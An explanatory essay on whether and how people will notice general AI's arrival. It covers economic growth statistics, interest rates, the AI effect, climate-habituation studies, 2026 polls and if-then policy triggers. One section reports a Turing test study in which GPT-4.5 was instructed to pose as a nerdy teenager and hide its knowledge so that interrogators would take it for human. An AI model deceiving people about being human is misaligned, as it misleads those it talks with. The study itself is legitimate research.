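Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, makes this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A clever, experienced immigrant finds a job or starts a company without anyone having to work out how to integrate them into the economy. Patel imagines billions of AI workers doing the same, some of them building firms from nothing. Those firms would have no old factory to protect, so David's explanation for the delay would apply to them much less.

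AI that did AI research could shorten the lag too, by quickly producing systems that are easier to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the speed-up would be unlimited, because research also needs computing power, money and real-world data. But they concede that they could be wrong, and that self-improving AI might cause some sudden effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow. They think people should build early warning systems for self-improving AI.

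The reply works for only some causes of delay. A capable AI system could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records and train the staff to use it. It couldn't finish a five-year drug trial in a week, vote for a change in the law, or work without chips and electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. Billions of AI workers would therefore need an enormous amount of construction first, unless they became much cheaper to run.

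AI should therefore spread fastest in digital work with few legal restrictions, such as programming. Patel observed in 2025 that coding dominated the revenue AI companies earned from selling access to their models, while consultants and accountants seemed to be gaining little.

### When people recognised the Industrial Revolution

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines entered commercial use. Smith wrote about pin-making and trade, but he didn't foresee an industrial economy running on coal. French writers were using the phrase "industrial revolution" by the early nineteenth century, and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845. The phrase became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in print in 1884, about a century after the changes he described had begun.

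During the Industrial Revolution, people noticed that something was happening even without that name for it. Weavers smashed machines in the 1810s, and visitors wrote about the mills of Manchester. But the new industries were a small part of the economy, so their rapid growth had little effect on total output.

Historians later found that growth across the whole economy had been even slower than they thought. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts cut this to about 0.5%, largely because earlier estimates had given too much weight to exceptional industries such as cotton. Total output grew faster, at about 2% a year by Crafts's estimate, because the population was also growing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the Industrial Revolution was remarkable for how long growth lasted,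 since the annual rate averaged less than 3%.

### How long growth figures take to show a change

Even perfect statistics may not reveal a small acceleration for years, because growth varies from year to year anyway. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year, and that individual years vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, roughly as in the United States since the Second World War. If a new technology raises the trend, the average over n years has a standard error of 2/√n points. The rise stands out at two standard errors when

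rise = 2 × 2/√n, so n = (4/rise)²

| New growth rate | Rise in percentage points | Years until the rise stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 64 |
| 3% | 1 | 16 |
| 4% | 2 | 4 |
| 6% | 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 8 | Less than 1 |

A rise in annual growth to 3% would take 16 years to distinguish from the old trend, but the first annual figure after a rise to 10% would be four standard deviations above it. The growth of half a percentage point a year in Crafts's revised figures would have taken 64 years to distinguish from zero, even with modern statistics from 1801 onwards.

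The calculation makes several assumptions that favour detection. It treats the old trend as known exactly, each year as independent of the last, and the new rate as starting on a known date and staying constant. In practice, economists have to estimate the old trend. With 50 earlier years of data, a rise to 3% would take about 24 years to stand out instead of 16. Bad years also tend to come together, and statistical offices revise their first estimates. Even under the original assumptions, the rise would have only a 50% chance of standing out by year 16, and observers would have to wait 36 years for an 84% chance.

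Whether the economy would reveal general AI therefore depends on how much the technology accelerates growth. A moderate acceleration could go unproved for decades, but people would soon notice an explosive one.

### Karpathy and the 2% economy

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, thinks it will cause neither. In October 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had looked for AI in figures for GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, and couldn't find it. He couldn't find computers or mobile phones either. The first iPhone, for instance, had no app store, and its effect was spread over the many years people took to find all its uses. He expects AI to spread in the same way and to "add up to the same exponential", with growth staying at about 2% a year.

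Karpathy thinks automation has been building on itself for centuries, and that AI will let this continue, as computers did. AI could therefore be important without speeding up growth. For example, if growth would have slowed from 2% to 1% without AI but stays at 2% with it, AI is responsible for half of all growth.

His prediction also depends on how he expects AI to enter workplaces. In a call centre, for example, he imagines AI handling 80% of calls at first, while people take the rest and each supervise several AI systems. He guesses that only 10 to 20% of the economy is knowledge work people could do from home, so even AI that did all of it would leave most work untouched.

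Patel objected that general AI would differ from earlier technologies because it would itself be labour, like adding billions of capable people. He thinks growth has stagnated in rich countries partly because their populations have. He pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of talented people and room to catch up. He added that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from about 0.2% to 2% without any one crucial invention, and that AI could cause another such change.

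Karpathy replied that computers and self-driving cars are also labour, and that they haven't changed the growth rate. He thought Patel was imagining a sudden jump to a completely flexible AI, whereas real systems would manage some things and fail at others. He was also suspicious of growth figures from before the Industrial Revolution, but said he was willing to be convinced either way.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's view that growth would stay at 2% isn't defensible, partly because Karpathy is denying the premise that general AI exists. That seems right about part of the exchange, since Karpathy's examples are of AI with gaps that people have to fill, while Patel is asking what happens when there are no gaps. Patel's examples of Hong Kong and Shenzhen are weak support for his case, because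 both could adopt technologies already invented elsewhere. But his main point still holds, because there is no obvious reason for an economy that can manufacture its own workers to keep growing at 2%.

The two views can both be right about different periods. Growth could stay near 2% while AI still needs people for part of almost every job, then rise quickly once it no longer does. In that case, the growth figures would show a clear sign of general AI only after it had arrived.

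### The American economy in late 2026

The most visible effect of AI so far is spending on the machines that run it. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment in American data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than went into the railway, electricity or motorway booms. Companies are investing on the basis of what they expect AI to earn, so the spending isn't evidence that AI already does much of the economy's work.

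The AI boom also adds less to growth than people might think. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Extra spending on data centres had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output.

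Furman's estimate from a year earlier sounded far more dramatic. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported his calculation that American growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation didn't estimate what AI spending caused, because it subtracted the spending and left everything else the same. The newer one does, by deducting imports and allowing for the lower interest rates and extra investment elsewhere that the economy would have had without the boom.

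Furman's model leaves out any gains from using AI. He thinks AI is beginning to make workers more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These figures are a poor measure of how far adoption has gone, because a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or occasionally drafts an email with it.

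*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on evidence available by June, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. AI's effects on employment were small and mixed, though there was some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. American productivity growth had risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the rise came from causes that predate generative AI. They still expect AI's eventual effects to be large.

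The productivity figures also depend heavily on the measure. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two measures for the year to early 2026. Output per hour of work rose by about 2.5%, which looks like the start of a boom. But total factor productivity, which aims to measure growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, rose by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how intensively firms used their existing staff and machines. One year is too short to establish a trend in either measure, and the J-curve could be holding down total factor productivity.

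These figures rule out the idea that AI is already causing explosive growth. They don't test Greg Brockman's suggestion that general AI arrived at about the time of GPT-6 Astra, because if general AI takes years to spread through the economy, the figures for late 2026 should look much as they do whether or not he was right. Narrower statistics may be more useful. Karpathy suggests watching call centres, where the work is digital, repetitive and easy to check. He would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because he expects some firms to replace staff and then rehire them.

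### What interest rates should reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates should give earlier warning, because they should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. If people expect AI to make them far richer in ten years, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so savings become scarce and rates rise. If they expect AI to kill everyone by then, they also have less reason to save, and rates rise too.

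The argument concerns real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the simplest version,

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate. ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, partly because they might die before then, and σ measures how much they dislike uneven living standards over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that growth was about to reach 30%, the rate would be 31%. In the data that Chow and colleagues examined, real rates had never risen above 5%.

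Some evidence supports each part of the argument. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that countries tended to grow faster after periods of high real interest rates, using data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. They also cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Nobody has good data on how interest rates respond to a risk of human extinction, since it has rarely seemed likely.

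The method works much less well if investors are unsure. The table uses the same simple model, but with growth of 2% for the next 20 years, after which it either stays at 2% or jumps to 30%. It shows the real rate on a 30-year bond, assuming all growth compounds continuously.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

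A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only a third of a percentage point to the interest rate. The bond is valuable almost entirely because its owner may need the money, and there is still a 90% chance of that. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would raise the rate by about the same amount. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at zero or 10%.

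Economists also dispute whether rates would rise at all:

- People save more when the future is uncertain, and general AI could make it very uncertain.
- The gains may go mainly to people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds worry about their wages and save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.
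- Growth isn't a single thing, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out. If AI mostly brought new goods, such as treatments for ageing, people might save in order to afford them.

Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They replied that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, so interest rates should rise even if only the rich expect to gain, and that growth of 30% would benefit almost everyone. Their first answer works only if those investors also trade in safe bonds, but in the opposing model, people who don't own the AI companies set the price of those bonds.

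Investors may also be wrong. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency, then fell by a third in about a month. Someone who thinks investors are underestimating AI could bet on higher interest rates, as Chow and colleagues suggest, but might have to wait many years to be proved right, and few professional investors can lose money for that long and keep their clients.

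### Rates and share prices in 2026

Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that growth of 10% or 30% would certainly show up in interest rates if investors expected it, but growth of 5% would be hard to detect. The American 30-year real rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, which he said was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal range. The 10-year real rate has also risen, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.95% in early December 2026, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

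A Reuters columnist suggested that bond investors may have started responding to AI companies' spending plans. Heavy borrowing to build data centres pushes up interest rates even if nobody expects general AI. Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. Michael Barr, a governor, expects AI to raise it, while the views of the chair, Kevin Warsh, imply that AI will lower it.

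The balancing interest rate, r\*, has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI news was behind the increase. They added up the rate's movements in the three-day periods around AI model releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing accounted for only about a fifth of the increase, and they call the rest a puzzle.

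Bond investors seem to react to new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. By the simple formula, investors responded to faster AI progress by expecting slower growth or worrying less about a catastrophe.

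The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by three finance researchers, questions whether falling yields mean pessimism about growth. The researchers argue in related work that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download. When those releases are included, the total effect of AI releases on yields is hard to distinguish from zero.

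Share prices look more like a sign of confidence in AI. By Furman's figures, seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. But investors can value a company highly because they expect it to take business from its rivals, even if they expect no change in overall growth. In theory, too, general AI could raise or lower share prices. Explosive growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction would lower share prices.

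Interest rates and share prices moved in opposite directions in November 2026. The 10-year real rate rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). This increase is almost as much as a 10% chance of explosive growth adds to the 30-year rate in the table. But investors were selling AI shares that month and worrying that AI investment would slow, according to *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The article linked the bond market's movements to cheaper oil, lower expected inflation and central banks that seemed more willing to raise interest rates.

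## How do people respond to gradual change in AI?

Investors and statisticians look for signs of general AI in data, but most people judge AI by what they see it do, and they become harder to impress as it improves. A feat that amazed people one year may seem ordinary the next. If that keeps happening, AI could acquire one human ability after another without many people feeling that anything important had changed.

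The AI effect is the habit of no longer treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck described it in her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler usually gets the credit for the shortest version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Speech recognition, route planning and handwriting recognition were once AI research problems and are now phone features.

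### When it is reasonable to be unimpressed

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He had changed his standard after a machine came close to meeting it, but he had also learned that a machine could play chess very well without general intelligence.

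Yudkowsky defends sceptics who decide, after a machine manages a task, that the task was less impressive than they had thought. Enthusiasts complain that these sceptics keep moving the goalposts, but he thinks the enthusiasts overlook a selection effect: the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overrated. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. The same selection effect is behind his doubts about a "fire alarm", a clear signal that general AI is close.

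Suppose experts think that five tasks each need 100 units of ability, but the tasks actually need 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160. As AI improves, it does the 40-unit task first, and anyone who trusts the experts' rating concludes that its ability has reached 100.

| Task completed | Ability it really needed | Ability people infer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 100 | 60 too high |
| Second | 70 | 100 | 30 too high |
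| Third | 100 | 100 | None |
| Fourth | 130 | 100 | 30 too low |
| Fifth | 160 | 100 | 60 too low |

AI's first successes should count for less as evidence of progress towards general AI, as Yudkowsky argues. By the same reasoning, the last ones should count for more, because the tasks AI masters last are the ones whose difficulty people underestimated. Someone who has learned to dismiss every success will therefore be most wrong when general AI is close. Nobody can tell how close it is, because there is no agreed list of the tasks that make up general intelligence.

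One way to tell whether a sceptic is discounting a machine's achievement fairly or making an excuse is to look at how the machine did it, since a method that works only for chess is weak evidence of ability at anything else. Another is to check whether the sceptic had accepted the standard before a machine met it.

The standard can also become easier. Musser observes that the meaning of "AGI" has slipped since it was a technical term.

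Some of the AI effect seems to come from people protecting the idea that humans are special, rather than from learning that a task was easy. In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human qualities, such as morality or having a personality, as more essential to being human. News that a machine can do something new isn't evidence about the importance of morality, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't justify this response.

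### How AI passed the Turing test

The Turing test is the best case for studying the AI effect, because people had argued for 75 years about what it would mean for a machine to pass. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the version that most scholars regard as standard. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The 126 psychology students from the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific filled the human roles in 1,023 games.

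The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages with a little slang, and doesn't know a great deal. Interrogators who had to choose between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 playing this character and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, playing the same character, in 56%, which is statistically no different from guessing. Without the character, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was picked in only 23% of its games, which shows that interrogators weren't always guessing.

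It is hard to say when AI first passed the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed by fooling a third of the judges. Jones and Bergen ran two studies, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), in which interrogators talked to one partner at a time.

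| Study | Best model | Games in which interrogators took the model for a person | Games in which they recognised a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner at a time | GPT-4 | 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024, one partner at a time | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| 2025, both at once | GPT-4.5 | 73% | 27% |

In the 2024 study, interrogators did no better than chance with GPT-4, but they still judged real people to be human more often. The 2025 paper was the first to report a pass in the standard version of the Turing test, and its final version came out in a leading journal on 19 May 2026 (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*). Yet Altman was already talking about the test as something in the past in October 2024, five months before the first reported pass. If people can't agree to within a year or two on when AI passed a test with written rules, they are unlikely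 to agree more closely on when general AI arrived.

### What people made of it

The reaction to AI passing the Turing test was muted. Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) appeared in The Week more than a year after the first version of the paper, in a series called "Under the Radar". The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) called for a new benchmark. These few headlines can't show what most people thought, but nobody seems to have treated the result as the start of a new era.

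In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Gary Marcus argued that the result hardly matters, because chatbots from ELIZA to GPT-4.5 have exploited people's tendency to see intelligence in anything with human mannerisms. Marcus had already proposed a different test in 2014, in which a machine would have to follow a television programme and answer questions about it. He also quotes two researchers who called the Turing test a poor goal for AI in 1995. These critics objected to the test long before any machine passed it, so they didn't change their standard in response to the result.

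In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three views of how language models have done on the Turing test: they passed and are therefore intelligent, they passed but aren't intelligent, or they haven't passed. The experimenters have also revised their view of the test. One of them, Bergen, said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI can now answer many questions better than people, so the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and not intelligence.

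The experiment supports Bergen. Turing had imagined an interrogator asking about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. One of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Wide knowledge of the world would have been a sign of a person in 1950, but by 2025 it was a sign of a machine, and GPT-4.5 had to hide its knowledge to pass.

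Yudkowsky's selection effect explains some of the indifference. The Turing test was easier than it looked, because a machine could win by imitating a teenager's style. But style can't fully explain the win, because, as Jones and Bergen point out, GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. The result also held when the researchers later repeated the experiment with conversations of 15 minutes instead of five.

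### How unusual weather becomes normal

Climate researchers have studied gradual change for longer than anyone has studied reactions to AI. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied what people compare the weather with when they find it unusual. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted by people in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week.

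Moore and colleagues then compared each week's temperature with the 1980s average for the same place and season. Temperatures had changed more in some counties and seasons than in others since then, so they could compare places where a certain temperature was new with places where it had been common for years. The study was observational, but they controlled for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

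People tweeted more about extreme temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. But after about five years of unusually cold winter weather, they tweeted about it no more than about normal weather. This suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years. People had come to expect these temperatures but still minded them. In a simulation of a century of high emissions, the average year was only slightly warmer than people's shifting idea of normal, and about a quarter of years would have felt cooler than expected.

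Moore and colleagues studied only ordinary temperatures, and they warn that people may not get used to floods, storms and wildfires in the same way.

### A frozen lake and a rising line

How easily people notice gradual change may depend on how it is presented. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 799 people in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They all read about an imaginary town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. Half then saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

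People who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 out of 10, while people who saw the lake graph rated it at 7.5. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium. Those who saw the lake graph even thought the temperature had changed more than those who saw the temperatures did. Records from five real lakes produced a similar result, with ratings of 6.7 and 7.8.

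A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests why. The data contained no sudden shift, but 73% of people shown the lake graph thought they saw one, compared with 56% of those shown the temperatures. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact higher. The researchers used a statistical model to show that even an ideal observer would tend to make this mistake, because a run of unfrozen years looks like a change in the odds of freezing, while a run of warm years can look like ordinary variation.

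Tests of AI can produce continuous or binary data. METR's time horizon is plotted as a rising line, while AI either has or hasn't reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people will find the medal more striking, even if it reflects the same progress. People may also misremember the progress as sudden, so that most sincerely name a month when general AI appeared even though the models had improved smoothly.

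### Does this happen with AI?

Neither climate study shows that people will get used to AI in the same way. Liu and colleagues measured people's reactions to a single graph, so they tested the effect of presentation rather than how people get used to change over time. Moore and colleagues did study how people get used to change, but AI is changing much faster than the weather.

Speed matters because of how a moving standard works. If people compare the present with what they were used to some years ago, then

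change they notice = yearly change × age of their standard in years

If a place warms by 0.05°C a year, people who compare its weather with that of four years ago are looking for a change of 0.2°C, far less than the several degrees by which winters ordinarily differ. But in METR's latest figures, the time horizon of the best models grows tenfold in a year. Even someone whose idea of AI was only six months old would find that the newest models could do tasks about three times as long as they expected. The change would be hard to notice only if people updated their idea of AI almost every month, because the newest models would then manage tasks about 20% longer than expected.

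People may also miss progress in AI because they never see the new abilities, rather than because they have got used to them. Few people ask an AI system to prove a theorem or do a week's programming. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may have seen little difference between one year's model and the next.

Repeated polls give a rough check on whether concern about AI fades. Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It was still 50% in 2025. Concern should have fallen if people had got used to AI, and should perhaps have kept rising if they had been following its abilities closely, because models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025.

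Politics seems to matter as well. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups had seen the same advances in AI, so neither those advances nor getting used to AI can explain on its own why only liberals became more worried.

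### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks of AI then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he judged current models low-risk.

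Coxon's resignation was news about a person rather than a new AI ability, and it was easy to understand because a resignation either happens or doesn't. But it came soon after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody can say how much of the surge the resignation caused.

Of several polls of Americans that month, the AP-NORC Center's gave the most detailed results on the pace of AI. It interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. The share who thought it too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep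 AI under human control.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams had published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Pollsters word their questions differently, so the higher figure doesn't mean fear rose in the meantime.

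All these polls came when AI was getting unusual attention, so they may overstate how worried people will be in a year. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. In those six months, AI had settled famous mathematical conjectures and OpenAI's president had welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Either people hadn't noticed, or they didn't think these developments would affect their daily lives.

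None of these questions is about whether general AI already exists. In a related finding from 2023, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, reported that about one in five American adults believed some AI was already sentient. Few experts would have agreed. A poll about general AI would be difficult to interpret because the public, like experts, would judge it by different standards. One person might say yes because a chatbot seems clever, and another might say no because it can't drive a lorry.

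### Awareness, worry and action

People can be aware of a change without worrying about it, and can worry about it without doing anything. Most Americans say AI is advancing too fast, so they are clearly aware that it is advancing quickly. But these polls don't show whether they know how capable the best models are, since someone could think AI is moving too fast because of a news story about data centres.

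People also worry about AI, but much of that worry isn't about general AI. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He has good reason to worry about that even if he doesn't know whether general AI has arrived.

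People also say they want AI development to be safer and slower. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked what the companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. However, these answers don't show what people would give up for these changes, since agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice.

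The evidence shows that the biggest gap in people's response is action on the largest risks. Pluralistic ignorance is a weak explanation for this among the American public, because newspapers report that three quarters of the country shares the same worries. A more practical obstacle is that worried voters have nobody obvious to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

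Americans did act when they had a direct choice. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Unlike the risks of general AI, these costs were visible near voters' homes and came with a set date for a yes-or-no vote.

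## How can governments and developers prepare without a clear signal?

Preparing for general AI has no set deadline, unlike the ballots in which voters rejected data centres. Governments and developers can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk starting too late.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose the arrival of general AI would cost a country 20 (in billions of pounds, say) unless its government had prepared, and that preparing costs 1. If p is the probability that general AI arrives in the years the government is planning for, preparing is worth the money when

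p × 20 > 1, so p > 5%

A government can therefore have good reason to prepare even if it thinks general AI probably won't arrive in that time. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the estimated chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2027 was 10%, already above this level.

Waiting would be cheaper if a signal came early enough. The table is based on a 10% chance of general AI and a perfectly reliable signal two years before it arrives.

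| Policy | Cost if general AI doesn't arrive | Cost if it does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Prepare now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the signal, if preparing takes one year | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wait for the signal, if preparing takes five years | 0 | 20 | 2 |

If preparing takes five years, waiting for a signal is as bad as never preparing, even if the signal is never wrong. If preparing takes one year, waiting costs a tenth as much as starting now. Yudkowsky's argument against waiting for an alarm is therefore strong for slow precautions, such as training enough inspectors, and much weaker for an emergency plan that officials could write in a few months.

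Real signals are sometimes wrong, but it can still be worth acting on them. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it averts. Suppose that loss is 20. A precaution that costs 1 is then worth taking if the probability is above 5%, so even a signal that is wrong nine times out of ten would justify it. Halting AI development for a year might cost 10, and would need a probability above 50%. It therefore makes sense to take cheap precautions on weak signals and save expensive ones for strong signals.

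False alarms can also do harm beyond the expense of responding to them. In 1976 the American government feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse people, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials who have been through a false alarm like this may hesitate to act on the next warning.

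A government can also prepare for the wrong thing. Britain had long planned for an influenza pandemic, and its Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. If the preparations in the example have only a 50% chance of suiting the danger, they avert a loss of 10 on average, and the break-even probability doubles to 10%.

The formula depends heavily on the size of the loss, which people dispute as much as the probability. Someone who puts the loss at 20,000 would prepare at a probability of 0.005%. Almost any precaution could be justified by assuming a large enough loss.

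### Policy triggers

A policy trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges a developer or government to act once an AI system meets it. Karnofsky described the approach in 2024 in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse. People who disagree about whether the model is general AI can still agree on the test. They can also choose the response before anyone has money at stake in a particular model.

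Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks of this kind, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises certain minimum protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include access controls and classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests.

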